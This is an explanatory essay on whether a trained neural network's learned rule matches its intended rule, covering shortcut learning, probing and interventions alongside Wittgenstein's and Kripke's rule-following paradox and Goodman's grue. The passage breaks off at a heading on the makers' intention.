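# Do the features a neural network learns match the rule it was trained to follow?

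## What is the difference between the intended rule and the learned rule?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through many simple arithmetic steps. Engineers collect examples of inputs with the outputs they want, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until its outputs match, so nobody writes down the rule that connects inputs to outputs. The intended rule, also called the training target, is the rule the engineers have in mind, such as answering "cat" when the picture shows a cat. The learned rule is what the trained network does, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

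The two rules can agree on every training example and differ on other inputs. Similarly, philosophers have long asked whether a finite record of a person's answers can show which rule that person is following. Researchers have more evidence about a network, because they can read and alter every number it computes on the way to its answer.

### Networks, training and loss

A network consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as a⁽⁰⁾ = x and a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾). The first list is the input x, for instance the brightness of each pixel, and layer l computes its list from the one before it. The numbers in these lists are the network's activations, and the last list is the output.

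Within a layer, the arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition, plus a nonlinear step such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The multipliers, called weights, stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input. GPT-2 small, the language model Munigety (2026) examined in *From Correlation to Cause*, is tiny by current standards but still has about 124 million adjustable numbers in 12 layers, with a running list of 768 activations for each word or piece of a word. As Budding (2025) points out in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the weights determine how the network processes an input, and there is no separate store of rules. "The learned rule" therefore describes what the network does and need not correspond to any statement inside it.

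Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function ℓ gives each answer a penalty, close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The training loss is the average penalty over the n examples:

L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here w is the set of all the weights, f(xᵢ) is the network's answer to the i-th input, and yᵢ is the answer the engineers want. The training procedure calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower L. It then nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many times.

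That sum includes only the n examples, so two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on those examples have the same loss, even if their outputs differ widely on other inputs. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that minimising this loss within a single training environment does not push a network to separate what causes the label from what is only correlated with it. For example, if a hospital takes sharper X-rays of its patients at higher risk of pneumonia, image sharpness predicts the disease in that hospital's data, and a pneumonia detector can lower its loss by relying on sharpness.

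### Two rules, one set of examples

Let f∗ be the intended rule and f the learned rule. They agree on the training set if f(x) = f∗(x) for every input x in it. If two rules agree on the training set, an input on which they give different answers is called a distinguishing input, and it always lies outside the training set.

Suppose the training pictures show only red squares and blue circles, each labelled "square" or "circle". The engineers want the network to classify by shape, but classifying by colour fits the labels equally well, since every square is red and every circle is blue. A blue square is a distinguishing input because the shape rule gives "square" and the colour rule gives "circle".

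Shape and colour are not the only candidates. With two shapes and two colours there are four kinds of picture, and the training set fixes the answer for two of them. That leaves four rules:

| Picture | In training? | Shape | Colour | "Square" if red or square | "Square" if red and square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | yes | square | square | square | square |
| Blue circle | yes | circle | circle | circle | circle |
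| Blue square | no | square | circle | square | circle |
| Red circle | no | circle | square | square | circle |

A network that labels the blue square correctly may still follow the "red or square" rule, and testing it on a red circle would show whether it does. The number of rules that fit the training data grows quickly as pictures vary in more ways. Ten yes-or-no properties make 1,024 kinds of picture. If a training set covers 1,000 of them, a rule can label each of the other 24 either way, so 2²⁴ rules, nearly 17 million, fit the training set perfectly. Training still ends with one rule. A learning procedure's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer that rule over others that fit equally well.

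Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places, because it had learned to use location.

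Location was a shortcut here, a property that goes along with the right answer in training but is not part of the intended rule. The new pictures with the old arrangement were in-distribution, meaning they were the same kind as the training data. The rearranged pictures were out-of-distribution, and the change from one kind to the other is a distribution shift. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) defines a shortcut solution as one that does well on the training distribution but has a far higher loss than the intended solution on some other distribution. In-distribution tests are the standard way to check a network, but as Geirhos and colleagues note, these tests cannot separate rules like these three, however many pictures the testers use.

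According to the same paper, people mostly cannot write down the intended rule f∗ for a complex task, which is why they train a network. They know f∗ by judging individual cases, and they may have no settled judgement about some strange inputs.

Current systems face the same ambiguity when they learn from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) gave three models that handle both pictures and text a green cube named "dax" and a yellow sphere named "fep", then asked about a yellow cube. The examples did not favour either shape or colour as the basis for the names. Overall, the models tended to go by shape, usually more so with pictures than with written descriptions. When the written descriptions mentioned colour first, the models' choices shifted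 more towards colour.

### What there is to look at inside

A distinguishing input shows which rule fits the network's answers, but not how the network arrives at them. Budding gives the example of a classifier that might tell cats from dogs by their ears or by their pupils. Testing it on a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would separate the two rules. To look for what produces the answer inside the network, researchers examine its activations.

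A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes in its activations. If a layer has 768 activations, each input corresponds to a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a feature is often a direction in that space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness. When the point lies far along the furriness direction, the network represents the input as strongly involving fur. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions, though this causes some interference between the features.

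Researchers disagree about what counts as a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a feature to be causally relevant to what the network does. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses a broader definition, which includes any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in a network's activations or manipulate through them. The broader definition is more useful for comparing learned and intended rules because it leaves open whether a network uses a feature that it has.

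There are three ways to examine a trained network.

Behavioural testing means giving the network inputs and recording its answers. It is easy to run and needs no access to the network's internals, but it can distinguish two rules only if the test includes inputs for which they give different answers.

Probing means training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept from a network's activations. A typical probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and turns the total into a prediction. If the probe succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the concept.

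Intervening means changing activations while the network runs and observing the output. Ablation removes or neutralises part of the activations, for example by subtracting their component along one direction. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces part of the activations on one input with the corresponding part from another input. If the output shifts towards the answer for the second input, the replaced part was influencing the answer.

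### Present, used, still used

These methods bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that the intended concept is present in the network, that the network uses it, and that the network still uses it after a distribution shift. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the first two by dividing use into two steps. The network must extract a common representation for inputs that share a property, and that representation must influence downstream computation.

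A toy network for the coloured shapes shows how each claim can hold without the next. Let one layer hold two activations: s, which is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and c, which is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The final layer computes a score

z = p·s + q·c

with weights p and q, and the network answers "square" when z is positive and "circle" when it is negative. On a red square z is p + q, and on a blue circle it is −(p + q). A common choice of loss, the logistic loss, comes to ln(1 + e^−(p+q)) on both. Only the sum of the two weights matters, so p = 0, q = 3 and p = 2, q = 1 have the same training loss, about 0.049.

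When p = 0 and q = 3, shape is present, since a probe can recover it directly from s, but the network doesn't use it. Ablating s (setting it to zero) changes no answer. On a blue square the score is −3, so the network answers "circle".

Something similar happens in real networks. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network trained to count squares and rectangles. In its final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the activations at the position of a single object, yet swapping in activations from a picture with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, swaps changed the answer even though probes recovered the count poorly. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, could read colour perfectly from a late layer of an image network even before it was trained.

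With p = 2 and q = 1, a blue square scores 2 − 1 = 1, and the network answers "square". Setting s to zero changes the score to −1 and flips the answer, so the network is using shape. It also passes the red-circle test, and it follows the intended rule on these four kinds of picture.

Then the pictures change from filled figures to faint outlines, and the shape activation weakens to +0.3 for squares and −0.3 for circles. An outlined blue square now scores 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the network answers "circle". An outlined red circle scores −0.6 + 1 = 0.4, so the network answers "square". The weights have not changed, and a probe could still read shape from the sign of s, but colour decides every answer on outlines.

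Munigety reports a gap of this sort in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, by supplying the recipient's name. Munigety used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and found features that respond to particular names. Ablating one of these features lowered the model's preference for the matching name. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features responded much as before but had substantially less effect on the answer. This is one author's work on one small model and one narrow task.

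In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. Disabling the networks' learned attention patterns, which control how much each position in a string contributes to the answer, lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on strings like those in training but had substantial effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated across the networks (0.24), so the effect on familiar strings was a poor guide to the effect on unfamiliar ones.

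### What would count as evidence

A probe can provide evidence that shape is present in a network's activations if it can read shape from them on pictures in which shape and colour vary independently. If the pictures were all red squares and blue circles, a shape probe would be identical to a colour probe, so its success wouldn't show which feature was present. The probe should also be simple, because a complicated one may learn to compute the concept itself. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing its accuracy with that of a probe trained on random labels, which shows how accurate the probe can be without any real link between the activations and the concept. Given what Hermann and Lampinen found, an untrained network is also a useful baseline.

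Showing that a network uses a feature requires an intervention. If it uses shape, changing the shape feature while leaving colour alone should move the answer in the predicted direction, and a change of similar size elsewhere should not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a probe that distinguishes true from false in a language model. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. If ablation changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may not use the feature or, as Barez and colleagues warn, may hold the same information in a second place.

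To test stability, researchers have to repeat both the behavioural test and the intervention on the new kind of input, including pictures on which shape and colour disagree. The toy network gets outlined red squares right, so it would look sound if they were the only pictures tested. A network's success on one shift does not show that it will succeed on another. Joshi and colleagues make this point about a language model's refusals of harmful requests, where an intervention that changes refusal supports a claim about the tested conditions but not yet about new tricks for getting round refusals. A claim of stability therefore has to name the shift it covers, such as the one from filled figures to outlines.

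## Can a finite record show which rule is being followed?

Anyone who learns to add works through a finite number of sums, while the rule for addition covers infinitely many. Countless other rules fit the same sums. Philosophers have long argued about what makes it true that a person is following the rule for addition rather than one of these others, and some have concluded that nothing does. The modern debate grew out of a classroom example in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which discusses rules mainly in sections 138 to 242.

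### The pupil who adds two

Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who is taught to write out number series on command. At "+2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and he passes his teacher's tests on numbers up to 1000. When she asks him to continue the series beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She objects, but he thinks he has gone on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he agrees with her about all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil may naturally understand "+2" as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000.

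Wittgenstein argues that we can't explain why the pupil is wrong by saying that the teacher meant him to write 1002. She would also have had to mean him to write 1868 after 1866, and 100036 after 100034, and she can't have thought of every step, since there are infinitely many. She can truthfully say that she would have answered "1002" if someone had asked her, but Wittgenstein compares this to saying that she would have jumped in after a man if he had fallen into the water. It describes what she would have done, and doesn't show that her order contained all the steps in advance. Saying that she meant "write the next number but one, every time" doesn't help either, because the pupil can accept that sentence and understand it in his own way.

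In section 201 Wittgenstein draws a paradox from such cases. If any continuation fits a rule under some interpretation, it also conflicts with the rule under another, so it makes no sense to speak of obeying or breaking the rule. He immediately adds that this rests on a misunderstanding, and that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, describes how readers disagree about the passage. Michael Dummett, Crispin Wright and Saul Kripke think the pupil's case raises a real problem for the ordinary idea of following a rule. John McDowell and Barry Stroud think Wittgenstein was exposing a false picture of understanding, and that the problem disappears once that picture is rejected.

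### Plus and quus

Kripke's version, in his book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), has set the terms of the debate ever since. He offered it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and warned that Wittgenstein might not have approved of the wording. It uses an invented function, "quus", or quaddition:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

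Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Plus and quus both give 22 for 12 and 10. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125 but quus gives 5, because 68 is not less than 57. The two functions agree on all 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, so her record would fit both even if she had worked through every pair.

Now she meets 68 + 57 for the first time and answers "125". A sceptic tells her that she has always meant quus by "plus", so to keep using the word as before, she should answer "5". Kripke admits the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and the sceptic asks her to name that fact. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's explanation of the difficulty: "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

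Her answer to 68 + 57 doesn't refute the sceptic, even though addition and quus give different answers there. He can say that she meant quus and made a mistake, or he can switch to a variant of quus that differs from addition only when one of the numbers is 69 or more. That variant fits both the old record and the new answer. Each further sum rules out some of these variants but leaves infinitely many.

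Kripke's sceptic argues that no fact settles which function she meant, which is more radical than saying that nobody could find out. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains, he grants that she remembers everything she has ever done, that her arithmetic is faultless and that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. He also lets her draw on any fact about her mind or behaviour. If she still can't find one that makes it the case that she meant plus, it is because no such fact exists. Ginsborg has defended a reading on which the sceptic's challenge is about knowledge, but most commentators take it to be about what the facts are.

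The sceptic starts with the past only because he needs words with agreed meanings to state his case. If nothing made it true that she meant plus yesterday, nothing makes it true that she means plus today. The same argument applies to "green", "table" and every other word.

### Two conditions on an answer

Kripke sets two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls extensionality and normativity. The extension of a two-place function is the set of all its inputs with their outputs. For addition, it includes (57, 68, 125) but not (57, 68, 5). Hardly anyone disputes the extensionality condition, which requires the fact about the woman to pick out the function with exactly the right extension, including sums that no one will ever work out.

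Normativity is harder to define. Kripke says the fact must show how she is justified in answering "125" and is not just guessing. On a strong reading, meaning addition by "+" obliges her to answer "125", whatever she wants. Daniel Whiting has defended a version of this claim, while Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss have argued against it. On the weak reading, she ought to answer "125" if she wants to tell the truth. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, observes that nobody in the debate finds this conditional "ought" especially troubling. ("Kripkenstein" is a nickname for the position Kripke found in Wittgenstein.) Others, such as Martin Kusch, connect the condition with guidance, and want a state of mind that leads her to the answer and that she could cite to defend it.

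An objection that depends on the strong reading will persuade only people who accept that reading, but Kripke's most durable objections need only the extensionality condition.

### The candidates and Kripke's objections

Kripke considers at least ten kinds of fact. The record of her past sums fails at once, since he designed quus to fit it.

She might reply that she learned a procedure, not a list of answers. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. The sceptic answers that by "count" she may have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless it was formed by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. If she explains "count" with a further rule, he can reinterpret that rule too. Her explanations have to stop somewhere, and the last rule she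 gives is open to the same challenge. So is a mental picture that accompanies the word "plus", because she would need a rule for applying it.

Kripke argues (pp. 32–35) that it doesn't help to compare her to an adding machine, or to say that she could build one that embodies what she means. If "machine" means a program, the program is a string of symbols, which the sceptic can reinterpret just as he reinterpreted "count". If it means a physical object, Kripke has two replies, which the lecture notes *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation* summarise by saying that the machine is finite and that it can break. It will only ever accept finitely many numbers, so infinitely many functions agree with everything it will do. And when a gear slips and the machine prints "5" for 68 + 57, its owner will say that it has malfunctioned, meaning that it should have printed "125". But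 what it should have printed depends on what its designer built it to compute, and a designer who had planned the slip would regard the same machine as working perfectly. The physical object alone doesn't determine which outputs are errors, and the designer's intention is just the kind of fact that the sceptic is questioning.

Wittgenstein had made a related remark in section 193. People often use a machine, or a drawing of one, to symbolize a particular movement and forget that real parts can bend, break or melt. The movement then seems to be fixed in the machine in advance, more firmly than it is in any real mechanism.

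The candidate with the most defenders is a disposition. A glass is fragile if it would shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, the woman might mean plus because she would give the sum if asked, even for numbers nobody has asked her about. Her dispositions cover far more cases than her past record does, and they would rule out quus as Kripke first defined it, since she is disposed to answer "125".

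Kripke first objects that her dispositions are also finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can define a new function that equals addition for all numbers small enough for her to have any disposition to add them, and 5 for the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this function "skaddition". Everything she is disposed to do fits both addition and skaddition. A defender may say that she would give the sum if she had a much larger brain and a much longer life. Kripke answers that nobody knows what such a creature would do, and that it might go mad. If the defender adds that she would use her new powers to carry out her intentions for "+", he assumes what he set out to explain.

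The theory that a person's dispositions fix what he means also rules out systematic mistakes. A man who regularly forgets to carry will answer "28" to 19 + 19. Most people would say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But on this theory he means addition without carrying, so "28" is the right answer.

Kripke's last objection, which he considers the basic one, is that a disposition only concerns what someone *will* answer, while meaning addition by "plus" concerns what she *should* answer. How much this adds to his other objections depends on how we read the normativity condition. The case of the man who forgets to carry doesn't depend on that reading, because it only requires a difference between right and wrong answers.

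Kripke thinks the sceptic can't be answered by pointing out that addition is simpler than quaddition, as some readers want to do. Simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses when they can't observe the facts directly, but the sceptic doubts that there is any fact for the hypotheses to be about. The appeal to simplicity also gives an odd account of how a person knows what she herself means, since she doesn't arrive at "125" by surveying her past sums and inferring the best explanation of them.

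David Lewis (1983) developed a stronger version of this idea. He held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that the correct interpretation of a person's words assigns them the most natural meanings that fit how she uses them. Quadding involves doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones, which makes it a less natural meaning. On this view, simplicity helps determine that she means plus, rather than merely being evidence that she does, so Lewis escapes Kripke's main objection. Paul Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties, such as charge, and mathematical functions. It is also unclear why she should have any special authority about what she means if the structure of the world decides it. James Shaw has recently tried to keep Lewis's insight without the metaphysics by appealing to the everyday idea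 of the most regular and uniform way to continue.

Finally, someone might say that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state, which nobody can explain in terms of anything else. Kripke concedes that this may be impossible to refute, but calls it desperate. The state would have to fit into a finite mind and settle the answers to infinitely many sums. The person in that state would also have to know, without inference, what it required in each case.

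### Dispositions built from small steps

Defenders of dispositions have worked hardest on the finitude problem. Simon Blackburn pointed out that a glass on Earth is also disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps the woman has dispositions about gigantic numbers in the same way. Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of glass, but the woman would need a brain perhaps the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but nobody concludes from this that she now has the potential to be world champion.

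Jared Warren (2020) avoids the giant brain by splitting long sums into small steps. In Guardo's account of the proposal, a person has a simple disposition to answer "4" to 2 + 2. She has a complex disposition to answer "3,997" to 1,091 + 2,906, because she would get there by adding the digits one column at a time. If the numbers are too long for her to finish adding, she has a composite disposition, which means that for each column she is disposed to carry out the step that belongs there. For example, someone so slow that she would die before reaching the fourteenth column can still add the 1 and the 3 in it.

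In school addition, a pupil works through the columns from right to left. In each column she adds two digits and a carry, a + b + c, writes down the last digit of the total, and carries 1 if the total is 10 or more. For 68 + 57, the right-hand column gives 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1. The next column gives 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, so she writes 2 and carries 1, which becomes the first digit of 125. There are ten possibilities for each digit and two for the carry, so 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 responses, repeated column by column, are enough to add any two whole numbers.

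Guardo considers this a promising answer to the finitude problem, and it seems better than Blackburn's, since she could actually take every step. But the sceptic can still reply that she means skaddition and that her column steps are mistakes once the numbers get long enough. To rule this out, Warren has to say which of her dispositions count as getting it right, and he accepts that the finitude problem depends on the problem of error.

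He proposes that "+" means addition for her if she has a general and stable disposition to give the sum in normal situations. A situation is *normal* if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, is interfering with her thinking. Her disposition is *general* if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and *stable* if the proportion of other answers shrinks towards zero as she keeps trying.

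Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, criticizes each condition. Oxygen and alcohol both affect how people think, so Warren needs to explain why only alcohol interferes. He appeals to the circumstances in which human thinking evolved, but Berg isn't sure how persuasive that is. The general condition needs a way of grouping situations. But a person may use "bank" mostly for financial institutions and occasionally for the side of a river, and the rare uses aren't errors. Berg asks why a person's rare answers to "+" problems are errors rather than correct uses of a second meaning.

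He objects to stability with a version of quus that varies with time. Suppose she works out 68 + 57 repeatedly, and "temporal quaddition" gives 5 on every prime-numbered attempt and the ordinary sum on all the others. If she always answers "125", her answers differ from temporal quaddition only on the prime-numbered attempts. Primes make up 25% of the first hundred numbers, 16.8% of the first thousand and about 7.8% of the first million, and their share tends to zero. Her answers therefore become stable, in Warren's sense, for temporal quaddition as well as for addition. Warren could instead require the function with the fewest mismatches, but real people make occasional mistakes, and a function tailored to include hers would fit her answers better than addition does.

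Guardo thinks that a gap would remain even if a more careful definition dealt with all this, and he calls his argument for this the Privilege Argument. The woman is now disposed to answer correctly when sober, and she may also now be disposed to answer wrongly when drunk. Guardo asks why the sober disposition should fix what she means. Replying that it gives the right answers would be circular, since the theory is meant to explain what makes an answer right. Calling the conditions "ideal" raises the same question. Guardo compares this with the claim that the brain stores general knowledge in the neocortex. Scientists who make that claim can cite evidence from patients with brain damage and from brain scans, and can sketch how the mechanism might work. He asks for something comparable from anyone who identifies meaning with one class of dispositions.

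The demand seems fair. Warren explains well how a finite person can have dispositions that bear on every sum, but doesn't yet explain why those dispositions determine which of her answers are correct.

### Giving up the reduction

Many philosophers conclude that the search for a fact that fixes meaning was misconceived, because the sceptic will only accept a fact described without mentioning meaning, intention or understanding. Non-reductionists reject that restriction. They hold that it is simply a fact that someone means plus by "plus", and that we shouldn't expect it to be explained in terms of simpler facts. Colin McGinn and Boghossian both complain that Kripke dismissed this option too quickly, since calling a state mysterious doesn't show that it doesn't exist.

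McDowell's version draws on what Wittgenstein wrote straight after the paradox. The regress from "count" to "quount" starts only if understanding a word always means interpreting it, that is, replacing one expression with another. People who have learned to add just add, and if asked for their reasons, they soon run out and can only say, in the words of *Philosophical Investigations*, "This is simply what I do." McDowell doesn't consider this a defect in their knowledge. On his view, someone who has grown up in the practice can see that 1002 comes next without inferring it from marks and noises that an outsider could also observe.

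Boghossian is sympathetic to non-reductionism but sees a new regress here. If following a rule means accepting it and then working out what it requires in a particular case, the working out is an inference, and inferring is itself a way of following a rule. Alexander Miller replies that a trained person goes directly from the rule to its application, without this extra step, and that this is what Wittgenstein meant by obeying a rule blindly. The reply stops the regress but does little to explain how training on a few hundred sums commits a person to one answer for every other sum.

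Ginsborg looks for a middle way. She points out that Wittgenstein's example concerns a pupil, who earlier in the book learns to copy the numerals 0 to 9 and then to continue the series of natural numbers, before he has met any order such as "+1". He can't be applying a rule he already grasps, because he comes to grasp rules through exercises like these. Wittgenstein also gives simpler examples, such as continuing a row of dots or clapping whenever someone else claps. Ginsborg calls the ability "going on" and thinks it comes before rules. The pupil who writes 1004 goes wrong in a primitive sense, in that his step doesn't fit the steps before it, whether or not anyone has a rule in mind.

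On Ginsborg's view, the woman means plus because she is disposed to give certain answers and takes each one to be appropriate to what she did before. The second condition adds the "should" that dispositions alone lack. But the pupil who writes 1004 also feels that he is going on appropriately, so that feeling can't be what separates him from his classmates, and Ginsborg has to treat it as a basic fact that his answer doesn't fit what came before. Critics, including Claudine Verheggen and Miller, object that a pattern of appropriate answers still fits more than one function. If the woman's sense of what is appropriate fails at very large numbers, it can't rule out that she means skaddition.

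### Agreement with other people

Kripke accepts, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means plus. But he rejects the conclusion that nobody ever means anything, because it would make the words used to state it meaningless too. He calls his response a "sceptical solution", modelled on David Hume's treatment of causation. A "straight" solution would instead find the missing fact.

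Kripke asks when people may properly assert the sentence "Jones means plus by 'plus'" and what use it is to them, instead of what would make it true. They may assert it when Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and his mistakes are ordinary ones, such as forgetting to carry, rather than bizarre ones, such as answering "5" to 68 + 57. Such assertions are useful because people rely on each other's answers, as when a customer asks a grocer for five apples and depends on him to count as she does. People mostly do agree, and Kripke treats their agreement as a fact that needs no deeper explanation.

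On this account, a person considered alone can't follow a rule. A Robinson Crusoe isolated from birth could check his answers only against his own confidence, so whatever seemed right to him would be right. In a community, others can tell him when he has made a mistake.

Blackburn objects that a community is in the same position as Crusoe. Its members' combined dispositions are still finite, so all of them could be skadding in agreement. And if whatever seems right to Crusoe is right, the same holds for whatever seems right to everyone. Wright (1984) likewise holds that a community can't secure an objective meaning any better than a lone speaker can. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker add that a practice requires many occasions but not necessarily many people, since Crusoe could check today's answer against the marks he made last year.

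Boghossian and others raise a deeper objection, that the sceptical solution relies on what it denies. Under that solution, people follow a rule of asserting "Jones means plus" when he agrees with them. But a sceptic can propose a different rule for the same sentence, such as asserting it when he agrees with them until the year 2100 and when he disagrees with them after that. Their practice so far fits both rules. If there is no fact about which rule they are following, there is also no fact about when they may properly assert that Jones means plus.

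George Wilson replies on Kripke's behalf that the argument only defeats one picture of meaning, in which a speaker first picks out a standard and then ties her words to it permanently. Guardo's *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* (2025) goes further and gives up correctness altogether. Meaning then depends on how far people's dispositions agree or, for someone alone, on how stable that person's dispositions are. This is probably the most consistent way to accept the sceptic's conclusion, because communication only needs people to respond alike. The drawback is that the man who answers "28" to 19 + 19 merely differs from his neighbours, and if they all forgot to carry, their answers would not be wrong.

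### Goodman's grue

A generation before Kripke's book, Nelson Goodman found a similar gap in reasoning about nature. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he defined the predicate "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. (Many later writers, including those of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, use a simpler version in which a grue thing is green before t and blue afterwards.) Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if someone digs up an emerald after t, the first statement implies that it will be green and the second that it will be blue.

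Goodman called a predicate projectible if its holding in observed cases is evidence that it holds in unobserved ones. "Conducts electricity" is projectible for copper, since one piece that conducts is evidence about the next. "Is a third son" is not projectible for the men in a room, since one man's being a third son is no evidence that the others are. "Green" seems projectible and "grue" (green if examined before time t and blue otherwise) does not, but it is hard to explain why. The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" doesn't by itself explain the difference, because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t and green otherwise) would need to mention t to define "green".

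Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more of their past predictions. Many philosophers have found this unsatisfying because it makes the difference depend on the history of language.

Goodman assumes everyone knows what "green" and "grue" mean, and asks which to use to predict the colour of the next emerald. After t, people can dig one up and look. Looking doesn't help with Kripke's question, which is whether a speaker has meant green or grue by the word "green" all along. If she has meant grue, then after t she will be wrong to call a newly found green emerald "green", even though nobody disputes its colour.

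Answering one question therefore doesn't answer the other. Someone who is certain what "green" means may still wonder why she should expect the next emerald to be green. And Goodman's appeal to past predictions assumes that the people who made them meant green by the word. Kripke's sceptic denies this, since everything they said before t would fit grue just as well.

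## What facts about a network could settle which rule it follows?

Kripke's sceptic let the woman who answers "125" cite any fact about her mind or behaviour, but nobody could have given her a complete account of how her brain produces her answers. Engineers have such an account of a neural network in the file that contains its weights. How far the weights settle which rule the network follows depends on what we mean by "rule". We may mean the *function* it computes (which output goes with each input), its *procedure* (the steps from input to output), or its makers' *intention* (the function they wanted it to compute).

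### The function

Imagine first a network that exists only as mathematics, with no rounding and no hardware. Each layer turns one list of numbers into exactly one other list, so the weights fix an output for every input the network accepts, including inputs that nobody will ever enter. (For a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next word, and any random choice between words comes afterwards.)

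A very small network can add two whole numbers, x and y, by giving each a weight of 1. A slightly larger one can compute quus, which gives 5 once either number reaches 57. Let [a]₊ be a when a is positive and zero when it isn't. The quus network computes

r = [x − 56]₊ + [y − 56]₊

output = 5 + [x + y − 5 − 200r]₊ − [5 − x − y − 200r]₊

For 12 and 10, r is 0 and the output is 5 + 17 − 0 = 22. For 68 and 57, r is 12 + 1 = 13, which makes the contents of both brackets in the second line negative, so the output is 5.

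The two networks can't be distinguished from a record of sums of numbers below 57. Someone who had the weights could distinguish them without trying 68 + 57, because only one network has a threshold at 56. The sceptic also can't appeal to enormous numbers, as he did with the woman. Her dispositions only cover numbers up to some size, but the formula x + y has a value for every pair. The idealised network therefore leaves no inputs for which a rule like quus would fit equally well.

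This holds only for inputs that the network accepts. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so its function is undefined for sums too long to fit, and infinitely many functions on longer sums are compatible with it. The sceptic's other possible question, how we know that the plus sign in the formula means plus, applies to every statement in mathematics, so it gives no special reason to be unsure about networks.

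### The machine that runs it

Kripke's objection to machines was that a physical machine is finite and can break, and that its output counts as a malfunction only by a standard from outside the machine. Rounding shows how this applies to networks. Many chips store numbers in a 32-bit format that can't represent every whole number above 16,777,216. In that format, the adding network computes 16,777,216 + 1 as 16,777,216, which is wrong by the formula x + y but right by the chip's rounding rules. Bikić and Mukherjee (2024), in *Pragmatist Intelligence*, similarly argue that right and wrong can't be measured in the hardware, and that an internal switching pattern counts as right only by an external idea of what the network should do.

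Kripke is correct that the physical object alone doesn't settle which rule a network follows. This causes little trouble in practice, because engineers can choose a standard that specifies the weights, the order of operations and the rounding rules. Unlike with a person, they have a file they can run on several machines, and if one machine gives a different answer, they can look for the fault.

However, a function doesn't determine which of its outputs are mistakes. If the weights give 28 for 19 + 19, 28 is the function's value for that input.

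### The makers' intention

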